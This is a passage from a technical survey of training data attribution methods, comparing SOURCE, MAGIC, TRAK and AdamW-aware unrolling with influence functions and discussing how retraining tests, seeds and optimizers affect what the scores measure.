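Most people who have checkpoints have only a few. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, a method for this case. SOURCE divides the training run into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each segment. It estimates these averages from the checkpoints saved in the segment.

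With a constant Hessian, the long product of factors has a simple form. Let segment $\ell$ have $K_\ell$ steps, average learning rate $\bar\eta_\ell$, average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$ and average gradient $\bar g_\ell$ for the example, and let $N$ be the number of training examples. Then

$$S_\ell = \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell), \qquad r_\ell = \frac1N\,(I - S_\ell)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

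$$\phi(\theta_{\setminus i}) - \phi(\theta) \approx \nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L \cdots S_{\ell+1}\, r_\ell$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the change in the weights at the end of segment $\ell$ if the example is left out during that segment. Each $S$ gives the share of an earlier change that remains after a later segment. In a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, less than 0.01% of the change remains along a direction with curvature 1, and 99% remains along one with curvature 0.001.

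With a single segment, the result is close to a damped influence function. For curvature $\sigma$, the segment multiplies the gradient by $(1 - e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$, which behaves much like $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ with damping $\lambda = 1/(\bar\eta K)$. In the 100-step segment, these two factors are 9.95 and 9.90 at curvature 0.001, and 1.00 and 0.91 at curvature 1. Wei and colleagues found the same damping for further training. Almost the same formula can therefore estimate sensitivity or contribution. To estimate sensitivity, it takes the gradients and curvature from the final weights, and $K$ is the number of extra steps. To estimate contribution, it takes them from checkpoints along the run, and $K$ counts the training steps that took place.

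SOURCE assumes that each example is equally likely to appear at any step of a segment, so it does not use the step at which the example actually appeared. It estimates the example's average effect over random batches, with the starting weights held fixed. Its target therefore lies between the run-specific contribution and the average contribution over everything the seed controls. Averaging SOURCE scores from several runs also averages over different starting weights.

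The assumption of steady gradients is crude, especially for an example whose gradient nearly vanishes once the model learns it. Using more segments helps but requires more checkpoints and computation. SOURCE also treats different steps as statistically independent, although each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies these two assumptions as the reason SOURCE needs much less computation than full unrolling.

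### Attribution across several stages of training

Developers often train large models on one dataset and then on another. An influence function cannot account for this order. The usual workaround is to combine the datasets and treat the final weights as optimal for both, which is unlikely if the model has partly forgotten the first.

SOURCE can treat each training stage as a segment. With two stages, the effect of an example from the first stage is $S_2\, r_1$, where $N$ now counts only the first dataset. Suppose the travel blog in the earlier example taught the model during pretraining that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the developer then fine-tuned the model on instructions. The factor $r_1$ estimates the blog's effect on the pretrained weights, and $S_2$ removes whatever fine-tuning would have overwritten. If the instructions include many questions about capitals, little of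 the blog's effect will remain.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* tested this with digits rotated by different angles. A network trained for 20 passes on images at 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 passes on images at 30 degrees. The scores had to predict how the final network's output on 30-degree test images would change after retraining on random halves of the first-stage data. A second experiment trained an image network on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on paintings. SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions in both experiments, but the comparison favored SOURCE because the influence functions had to treat both stages as one dataset.

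### How SOURCE compares with influence functions

SOURCE also did better in ordinary training. The tests ranged from tabular regression to fine-tuning GPT-2, with models of 560,000 to 120 million weights. SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments, and the influence functions used EK-FAC at the final checkpoint. With scores from one training run, SOURCE had the higher LDS on every task. When each method averaged its scores over ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, removing the images SOURCE ranked highest and retraining still changed more predictions than removing those chosen by other methods. No method accurately predicted the effect of removing a single example.

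SOURCE's advantage was larger for models that had not finished training. In two tests, the networks made only three passes over data with 30% of the labels or target values changed at random. Influence functions had done better than TracIn on fully trained models but did worse than TracIn in these tests. SOURCE remained the best method. With one run, it usually beat the other methods with ten runs.

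With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as influence functions. Averaging the weights within each segment, instead of the gradients and Hessians, reduces this to about three times as much. The extra compute may not be worthwhile for a model trained to convergence in one stage, since the two formulas should then give similar results.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom take the opposite approach with MAGIC and calculate the effect of a small change in the data without approximating the Hessian or averaging over steps. They treat the whole of training as one long function from the examples' importance weights, normally all 1, to the measurement. MAGIC computes the derivative of this function:

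1. Start at the end of training and calculate how the measurement changes with the final state.
2. Go back one step and load the state and the batch from that point.
3. Calculate how each example's importance weight affected the measurement through that step, and add the result to the example's score.
4. Calculate how the measurement depends on the earlier state, and repeat until the start.

MAGIC uses the backward pass of Hara and colleagues, except that "state" includes everything the optimizer carries from step to step. For Adam, that means the running averages as well as the model's weights. MAGIC also avoids storing every state by using an algorithm called REPLAY, which repeats parts of training to recover the states it needs. The number of states it holds at once therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

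Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by retraining on datasets that lacked a random 1% of the examples, keeping the same starting weights and data order. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual loss. The scores from TRAK and from influence functions with EK-FAC were so far from the right order of magnitude that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

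The Gemma-2B result covers only instruction fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It shows that MAGIC can trace the effect of the instruction data, but it doesn't test whether MAGIC can trace the effect of the pretraining text. The two other methods were also at a disadvantage in both tests because they weren't built to predict the outcome of a run with a fixed seed, which has no irreducible error. The tests did not include SOURCE, whose target is closer to that outcome.

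### An exact derivative is not an exact removal

MAGIC estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating linearly from the derivative, which describes the effect of slightly reducing the example's importance weight. The two-weight model shows how inaccurate this can be. Suppose it trains on A, B, A and B with a step size of 1, and A has importance weight $w$. The first weight then ends at $4w - 2w^2$. This is 2 when $w = 1$ and 0 when $w = 0$, so removing A lowers the prediction by 2. But the slope at $w = 1$ is 0, so MAGIC estimates no effect. With half the step size, the first weight ends at $2w - \tfrac12 w^2$, and MAGIC estimates a change of −1 when the true change is −1.5.

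So for an example that the model fits perfectly and has seen repeatedly, even an exact derivative through the whole run can be 0, just like the sensitivity. LDS was high when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, so such cases did not dominate in that test. It fell as they removed more, up to 20%, as one would expect when a linear approximation is extended further. Many other LDS tests remove half the data, so MAGIC might not reach the same 0.96 on them.

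Extending the line works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the importance weights changes the derivative only slightly. Otherwise the slope at full weight is a poor predictor of the effect of removing an example. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Changing the procedure can often fix this, but that does not help explain a model already trained the usual way.

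A simpler solution is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting weights as the starting point. MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data in those steps. In pretraining, those examples may matter most if the short early phase found in Pythia-410M is typical. The problem is smaller in fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights.

For each test input, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One CIFAR-10 image took about 15 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. The other methods took 20 to 100 times as long as training just to prepare their scores, but they can then score more images with little extra compute. For 1,000 images, MAGIC would need as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. MAGIC is practical for investigating a few important outputs of a model that takes little compute to train.

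### Errors from assuming the wrong optimizer

Most faster methods for large models still use the formula for ordinary gradient steps, even though most of these models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the error this mismatch causes from the error of the straight-line approximation and from the small random differences in computer arithmetic that would also affect retraining.

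They consider the optimizer the most serious mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure. A training log is enough to correct a formula that uses the wrong batches, data order or learning rates, but correcting the optimizer requires a new derivation. With ordinary gradient steps, leaving out an example shifts the next weights by a fixed multiple of its gradient. With AdamW, it also changes the running averages of the gradients and their squares, which alter the size and direction of later steps.

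Their method, AdamW-influence, therefore removes the example from the batch's gradient and follows the change through the weights and both running averages. The Adam version of In-Run Data Shapley does not follow effects on later steps. Deng and colleagues compared the scores with trajectory-specific leave-one-out values from retraining. The table gives some of the rank correlations, all for models trained with AdamW.

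| Model and data | Learning rate | Ordinary formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | $10^{-4}$ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
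| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula was better in every case, but in the first row even a sixfold improvement left the corrected scores nearly useless. These correlations are not comparable with MAGIC's 0.97, because ranking the tiny effects of single examples is harder than predicting the effect of removing 1% of the data.

### Why the error grows

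The error that remains after correcting the optimizer comes almost entirely from using a linear approximation for the change in the weights. At each step, the formula assumes that the gradient changes in proportion to the difference between the two runs' weights. The error from this assumption grows with the square of that difference and is multiplied by the learning rate. If doubling the learning rate also doubles the difference, each step adds about eight times as much error, while the effect being estimated only doubles.

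The number of training steps left after an example is used matters because each one adds its own error and passes on the earlier ones. On the handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues found that scores for examples near the end of training ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly, even at the highest learning rate. Scores for earlier examples were worse, especially at high learning rates.

Unrolling's scores are least reliable for the earliest examples, which is a problem for anyone using it to find out where a model first learned something. Deng and colleagues partly address this with a formula that estimates the error of each score from the original run alone. On both digit networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use the formula to set aside the scores most likely to be wrong.

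An experiment on choosing training data further tests this account. Deng and colleagues selected examples during training by their estimated effect on the validation loss a fixed number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds error to the estimate. On the digits, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 steps at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$, as one would expect if smaller learning rates keep the estimates accurate for longer.

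### What a record of training must contain

A method can only follow an example's effect through steps it has information about. How much it needs depends on which contribution it estimates.

| Method | Record of the run | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | Batch, learning rate and weights at every step | Run-specific contribution, by a straight-line approximation |
| Data value embedding | Compressed gradients of every example at the step that used it, and learning rates | The same, with approximate curvature |
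| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, learning rates, numbers of steps and the boundaries between stages | Contribution averaged over random batches |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly | Run-specific contribution, from the exact derivative |

Computing an example's contribution to a specific run requires a record of which examples were in each batch and the order of the batches. Without this, two identical documents from different points in training are indistinguishable. The record must also include the learning rates, the optimizer's settings, and either the weights throughout training or the starting weights with enough information to recompute the later ones. If the optimizer was Adam or AdamW, a checkpoint must include its running averages, since training cannot continue correctly from the weights alone. Random changes to the inputs, such as cropping and flipping CIFAR-10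 images, should also be recorded because they alter the gradients.

If a model is trained in several stages, the training record has to go back to the stage that used the example. No method, however accurate, can use a complete log of fine-tuning alone to determine what a pretraining document contributed.

Anyone with such a record can check it before relying on the scores by restarting training from one saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the record is missing something that affected training, and scores from a method that replays it will describe a slightly different run.

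## One training run or the average over many

An example's contribution to a single training run can vary with the seed and can differ from its average contribution over all seeds. In experiments on small language models, scores that were accurate for one run were almost useless for another.

### What averaging can recover

The formula from Ilyas and Engstrom that splits prediction error into a reducible and an irreducible part comes from writing the error as

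$$\hat f - f = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f] - f\big)$$

and squaring it. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because the prediction $\hat f$ does not depend on the seed and the deviations from the mean cancel out. A method that doesn't know the seed therefore does best by predicting the average outcome, and the variance between seeds remains as error.

The ratio that Vary and colleagues measured implies that the seed accounted for about 77% of the variance between single retrainings of the CIFAR-10 network. Removing fewer examples would probably raise this share, because the data would vary less between retrainings while the seeds varied as much as before.

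Ilyas and Engstrom consider predicting a particular run the harder problem, because perfect predictions for every seed would also give the average. Getting the average this way requires a separate attribution for each run. With MAGIC, ten seeds would take as much compute as 30 to 50 training runs for a single test input. The individual attributions also have to be accurate, and there is some evidence that they can be. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) applied MAGIC to ten CIFAR-10 networks trained with different seeds. The LDS averaged 0.91 when 1% of the images were removed and 0.78 when 5% were, each with a margin of less than 0.01. MAGIC therefore worked about equally well on each run, but the same image could still have very different scores in different runs.

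### When the seed matters more than the example

Nguyen and colleagues treat an example's effect as a random quantity with a mean and a variance. Their leave-one-out experiment produced 50 models from ten runs with an image and 50 from ten runs without it. They compared every model in one group with every model in the other, and often could not distinguish the average difference in test loss from zero.

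Larger and more complex models were noisier. When only the batches varied, the p-values for the handwritten digits averaged 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The transformer had about as many trained weights as the three-layer network, so model size by that measure doesn't explain the difference between those two. Adding training images first increased the noise and then reduced it, as every image's effect became small.

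These comparisons mix seeds, which adds noise that a matched comparison would remove. In the two-weight model with half steps, suppose both starting weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the runs with and without A share a start, removing A changes the prediction by −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the starts differ, the average is still −1, but the standard deviation is 1.3, larger than the effect. The results of Nguyen and colleagues therefore show that an average contribution is hard to detect, but not that an example's contribution to a particular run is noise, since that contribution has a single value once the seed and data order are fixed. The p-values are also rough, because the test treats all 2,500 pairings as independent although they come from ten runs on each side.

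The fast attribution methods did no better when averaged over training runs. For the two-layer network with random starts on the digits, none of their mean scores correlated with the mean leave-one-out effect. Influence functions and gradient similarity did correlate with the effect of one extra training step on the image, which is a local change to a finished model. Scores could also be stable without being accurate. Grad-Cos had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.331 for the true effects, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident.

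Earlier work had recommended averaging over seeds, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* calls the resulting average contribution "expected leave-one-out". Nguyen and colleagues argue that the variance also matters. They advise trusting the score for a training example and a test input only if the example's effect on that input is large compared with the noise, and they say that attribution cannot be used where no pair meets this condition.

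Finding these pairs by retraining takes a lot of compute. The pairs whose influence-function or gradient-similarity scores varied most between models also tended to have the most variable leave-one-out effects. Computing scores on several models could therefore help identify some unreliable pairs without retraining for each example.

### TRAK and its ensemble

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, averages over training runs as part of the calculation. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". For a classifier, it works as follows:

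1. Take $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the measurement, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and approximate it by a straight line near the final weights. Training then looks like logistic regression with the gradients as inputs.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to a manageable length but roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Score each example with a simplified version of the standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
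4. Repeat this for several models, each trained independently on a different random subset of the data, and average.
5. Set small scores to zero and move the others towards zero by a fixed amount, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for each prediction.

For a single model, step 3 gives

$$\tau_i = \varphi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\varphi(z)$ and $\varphi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the test input and the training example, $\Phi$ has the training gradients as its rows, and $p_i$ is the probability of the example's correct label. Park and colleagues note that influence functions with the Gauss-Newton Hessian lead to the same estimator. On one model, TRAK is therefore a final-checkpoint method, and its scores are close to zero for examples the model already fits.

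The ensemble in step 4 changes this. If each model trains on a random half of the data, about half the models are trained without a given example. Suppose the probability of its correct label is 0.99 in models that trained on it and 0.70 in the others. The average of $1-p_i$ is then 0.155 instead of 0.01, so a well-fitted example can still get a substantial score. TRAK averages this factor and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the averages, mainly for numerical stability.

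Park and colleagues give two reasons for the ensemble. First, averaging smooths out differences that come only from the seed, which training data cannot explain. Second, training on subsets handles duplicates better, presumably because some models are trained on neither copy, so either one could still affect them.

The scores therefore describe the learning algorithm. The model people use may not be in the ensemble, and if each subset is half the data, no model in the ensemble has trained on all of it. The average may also not describe any single run. If half the runs of the two-weight model started the first weight at 0 and the other half at 4, the contribution of A would be −2 in half of them and +2 in the rest, so the average of 0 would be wrong for every run.

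To save compute, Park and colleagues allow checkpoints from one run to be used in place of models from separate runs. Averaging over these checkpoints can remove fluctuations within the run, but they share a seed, so anything peculiar to that seed remains.

TRAK predicts average outcomes well. Its main competitor, datamodels, fit the scores directly to the results of thousands of retrainings. TRAK matched their LDS with, on average, less than a hundredth of the compute. These tests computed the LDS from the average output of five models per subset, so they measured the average outcome that TRAK's ensemble is designed to predict.

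### How far TRAK's rankings hold

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error that each approximation adds. It compares a training example's influence on a test point when the test point is the example itself and when the two are unrelated. The table gives the rough size of each quantity, leaving out slowly growing factors. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of weights, $k$ the length of the shortened gradients and $s$ the length of the vector of true weights, which the theory assumes to be large.

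| Quantity | Test point is the example | Unrelated test point |
|---|---|---|
| True leave-one-out influence | $s^2/n$ | $s/n$ |
| Error from the straight-line approximation | $s^2/n$ | $s/n$ |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | $s^2/n^{3/2}$ | $s/n^{3/2}$ |
| Score after shortening the gradients | $(s^2/n)(k/d)$ | $(s/n)\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The error from the straight-line approximation can be as large as the influence itself, so TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of examples. But related examples still have much larger scores than unrelated ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK is reliable for finding the most influential examples, and their experiments support this.

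Compressing the gradients to fewer numbers also shrinks the gap between the scores of related and unrelated examples. Based on the table, the true influences differ by a factor of about $s$, while the scores differ by a factor of about $s\sqrt{k/d}$. With $s = 100$, keeping one number for every hundred weights reduces the factor from 100 to 10, and keeping one for every ten thousand reduces it to 1, which leaves no gap.

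The main theorems assume fewer weights than training examples, well-behaved curvature and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. Most large neural networks do not meet these conditions. The theory also defines true influence without a random seed, so the theorems provide little information about differences between runs, and only an appendix covers averaging over the ensemble. Many attribution questions concern examples that are partly related to the test input, and these examples fall between the two cases in the table.

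### Examples that change the spread of outcomes

Averaging also hides changes in how much outcomes vary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of a measurement over training runs, with and without an example. If $X$ is the measurement with the example and $Y$ the measurement without it, they define, among others:

- mean influence, $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$
- variance increase influence, $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$
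- Wasserstein influence, which is larger the further probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Measuring influence by the change in the mean prediction over many training runs, or by the change in the whole distribution of predictions, can give different answers about which example matters most. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve through points and found one point whose removal shifted the mean prediction at a test input the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, and the neighbour had the highest Wasserstein influence, which measures the change in the distribution. On handwritten digits, they also predicted that removing certain training images would reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

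Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models, use unrolling to estimate how each would have ended up without a given example, and compare these estimates with the original models' results. When they removed a group of examples from the concrete-strength data, the predicted outcomes were closer to those of real retraining than the original models' outcomes were. Estimates for individual runs can therefore provide both the average and the spread across runs.

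### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

Unrolling through many runs is expensive, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask when an influence function at the final weights can replace it. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change as we reduce the example's importance. Averaged over random batches, and with a learning rate $\eta_t$, unrolling updates it by

$$r_{t+1} \approx r_t - \eta_t H r_t + \eta_t\, g$$

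where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss and $g$ the example's gradient. If the weights have settled at a minimum, $H$ and $g$ are constant and $r_t$ stops changing when $Hr = g$. If the Hessian is invertible, this gives $r = H^{-1}g$, which is the influence function.

The full result does not need a loss with a single minimum. It applies to ordinary gradient steps on independently drawn random batches, in runs that converge to a local minimum, and assumes that:

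- the gradients and curvature are bounded and change smoothly with the weights
- the learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough for their sum to be infinite while the sum of their squares is finite
- the weights and $r_t$ stay bounded
- at each local minimum, the example's gradient has no component along directions where the loss is flat
- the curvature in all other directions stays above some fixed positive value
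- near the minima, following the gradient leads to a minimum quickly enough.

Under these conditions, $r_t$ approaches the influence function plus a component along the flat directions. That component depends on the history of the run and may never converge. If training instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect $r_t$ to grow without limit.

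In a test on the concrete-strength data, the correlation between unrolling and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat directions hardly affected the predictions. These results support the theorem for a small regression network. The theorem does not cover large language models because they are usually trained with Adam and stopped before they converge.

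Unrolling and the influence function can agree and still both be wrong about the effect of removing an example. Suppose the two-weight model starts at $(0, 0)$ and makes ten passes over A and B with half steps. Removing A lowers the model's prediction by almost exactly 2. Unrolling estimates a drop of about 0.02, and with more passes both its estimate and the influence function's approach 0.

### Where this conflicts with the further-training view

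Influence functions can approximate a derivative through a whole converged run, while Wei and colleagues derive them as approximations to the effect of short further training. These results are compatible because, once a run has converged, the early steps affect the derivative only through flat directions. The derivative then depends mainly on the loss around the final weights, as does the effect of further training. Wei and colleagues also cover models that have not converged, to which the unrolling theorem does not apply.

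The two accounts also average over different things. Wei and colleagues kept one set of final weights and varied the order of the data in further training, at a tenth of the original learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues varied everything random in training, including the starting weights. A score from one model is an estimate for that model in Wei and colleagues' account, whereas in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' account, shifting the model by the score gives one approximate sample from the distribution of retrained models.

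Researchers mainly disagree about why influence functions fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. They argue that a method should match the distribution of retrained models, and report that common methods match it well for single examples. But removing one example barely changes that distribution, so a method that predicted no change would also match it closely. Wei and colleagues instead treat predicting leave-one-out retraining as a different problem from the one that can be solved using the final weights.

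Noise is certainly part of the explanation, but not all of it. The ten-pass run of the two-weight model has a fixed start and no noise, yet the influence function still misses nearly the whole contribution. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests the same, since it found no correlation between average scores and average leave-one-out effects, although ten runs may have been too few to reveal small effects. Retraining with many more seeds for examples with large effects would help separate the two explanations.

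### A language model learning arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch, with 86 million and 152 million weights. Half the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic, divided equally between four families:

- worked examples, which write out each step in the format later used for testing
- primitive facts, which are single calculations such as $88 \times 2 = 176$
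- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in words
- code traces, which show the steps as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The 200 test problems were all of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of them, and the main 152M model solved all 200 a third of the way through training.

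MAGIC failed on the full run of the 86M model. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the calculation went backward through 30,518 steps. At that rate it would grow by a factor of more than $10^{52}$, but single-precision numbers only go up to about $10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores for blocks of training text overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative at each step prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another.

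Each of these two figures comes from only 12 retrainings and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results cannot rule out a moderate correlation, but they do rule out the near-perfect accuracy that MAGIC had in fine-tuning. The limited scores are also no longer exact derivatives, so the experiment tested a modified method.

### Accuracy over 100 steps

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then tried much shorter stretches of training. They took four checkpoints of the 152M model and trained each for 100 more steps on 25,600 blocks that the model had not seen. They scored the blocks with MAGIC, then tested the scores on eight problems by retraining 48 times from the same checkpoint, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

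| Stage at the start | Problems solved (of 200) | Median LDS | Range over the eight problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

MAGIC can therefore predict the effects of removing pretraining-style data, at least over 100 steps. Accuracy usually fell as the window got longer. In one series with the 86M model, the LDS was 0.57–0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Windows with larger batches did better, but they also had fewer steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

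The windows were new short runs rather than sections of the original one. They used fresh data, batches of 512 blocks instead of 64, and a constant learning rate. The scores therefore measure each block's contribution to a 100-step continuation. This is a form of sensitivity for the checkpoint at the start of the continuation, measured for one data order instead of averaged over many. The scores do not measure how much any pretraining text contributed to the finished 152M model.

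Gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint did badly on the same retraining tests. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.10 in four 86M windows and was 0.21 and 0.13 in two 152M windows, compared with 0.57–0.99 for MAGIC. Its rankings looked plausible, with arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, so a reader who inspected only the top-ranked blocks might not have noticed the failure. The stronger alternatives, SOURCE and TrackStar, remain untested because they exceeded the available computing budget or did not produce usable scores.

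### Block rankings that hold for one run only

MAGIC's rankings of blocks predicted the results of retraining within the same run but were almost uncorrelated with rankings from other runs. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed only the batch size, the optimizer or a small constant in the optimizer, the rank correlations were between −0.010 and 0.091. Rankings from different seeds of the 86M model correlated at 0.00 to 0.08. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

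Within one window, rankings for different test problems agreed somewhat better, with correlations of 0.075 to 0.418. A block's rank seems to have depended more on the run than on the arithmetic problem being tested.

We can estimate how much averaging would help if we treat these rank correlations as ordinary correlations. If two runs correlate at 0.08, the top of the range for seeds, the scores from one run correlate at about 0.28 with the average over all possible runs. Raising that correlation to 0.9 would require averaging about 49 runs. If two runs correlate at 0.02, it would require over 200, and if they correlate at 0, no number would be enough. Ilyas and Engstrom are right that we can get the average from run-specific scores, but for single blocks of text this could take far more compute than training the model.

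### Patterns across families of data

The results for the four families and the web text were much more consistent. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues measured how often each kind of data appeared among the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks, relative to its share of the data, so a value of 1 is what chance would give. Worked examples and primitive facts were overrepresented in both groups, and this pattern held across seeds, settings and both model sizes while the models were learning.

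To find out how much the model depended on each family, they continued training from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing. For each family, they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes, using three seeds. The table compares the results with the scores from the 100-step window at the same checkpoint.

| Data removed | Frequency in the most helpful 5% | Frequency in the most harmful 5% | Problems solved afterwards (of 200) |
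|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 143.7 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

The arithmetic families that appeared most often at the extremes were also the ones the model depended on most. With four families, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24, and the difference between code traces and verbal procedures is small. The families rank in the same order by frequency among the harmful blocks as among the helpful ones. The strength of a family's effect on the test loss therefore carried over between runs, but whether it helped did not. Each family's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows.

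The deletion results have other possible explanations. Worked examples were the only family in the test format, so without them the model may have failed at the format rather than the arithmetic. In other tests, trained models solved up to 99% of problems in a familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems in English. The format explanation doesn't apply to primitive facts, which share neither the test format nor its two-step calculations, yet models trained without them still solved 22 fewer problems than models trained after random removal. Web text made up half the data, so removing 3,200 blocks of it took out only a quarter of the web text and raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57.1%, which could explain the improvement.

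Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also trained one 86M model on web text and another on code, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that started with code solved 130 problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC was very accurate over 25 steps of the arithmetic phase in both models, with an LDS of at least 0.995. But it scores only the data in those 25 steps, so it cannot attribute any of the 104-problem difference to the code.

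## How tests of attribution decide which model is being explained

Testing an attribution score means comparing it with a measured result, and the choice of result determines which kind of faithfulness the test can detect. MAGIC's scores for blocks of text would do well in a retraining test that repeats the run they were computed for, but badly in one that uses other runs.

### The target of each test

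| Test | What the scores are compared with | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds and average, as in the usual LDS | Average outcome on changed data | Average contribution |
| Retrain with the original seed and data order, as in the tests of MAGIC | Outcome of that run on changed data | Run-specific contribution |
| Train further from the final weights, with and without an example | Difference between the two results | Sensitivity |
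| Remove the top-scored group and retrain | Effect of removing a random group | Contribution of the group, run-specific or average depending on the seeds |
| Find mislabelled examples | Which labels are wrong | None directly |
| Find documents that state a fact | Which documents state it | None directly |
| Compare two methods | Each other's scores | None directly |

A method's success at finding mislabelled examples doesn't show how accurately it estimates sensitivity, even though a model usually fits such examples badly. Wei and colleagues measured sensitivities directly on the income data, and these separated wrong labels from right ones with a score of only 0.627. A perfect estimate of sensitivity would get the same score. A method that scored 0.9 would be better at finding wrong labels, but it could not be measuring sensitivity exactly.

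Testing whether a method finds documents that state a fact has the same problem. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, sentences labelled as containing a fact affected the model less than the sentences TrackStar selected. A method that ranked every fact-stating sentence first would have scored best at retrieval but worse than TrackStar when tested by the effect of a single training step.

### How a perfect method can fail

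Suppose that the two-weight model starts at $(3, 0.5)$ and trains with a step size of 1, and that starting weights average zero over all seeds. We can train it on both examples, on either one, or on neither. The table gives the prediction for the input $(1, 1)$ in each case.

| Training data | Prediction in this run | Average prediction over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 2.5 | 2 |
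| B only | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 3.5 | 0 |

A method that uses each example's exact contribution to this run ranks the four datasets in the same order as the middle column. Its rank correlation is therefore 1 with retraining from the same start, but −0.6 with the averages in the last column. The two correlations are swapped for a method that uses the exact average contributions. The sensitivity to both examples is 0, so a perfect estimate of sensitivity gives all four datasets the same score and fails both tests.

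The usual LDS targets the average over training seeds, but in practice a test can average over only a few. Vary and colleagues correct for this by training on each subset with at least two seeds, estimating the seed's share of the variance from the differences between seeds, and subtracting it. On CIFAR-10, this correction would raise a correlation of 0.4, measured with two seeds per subset, to about 0.66. Their approach also reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

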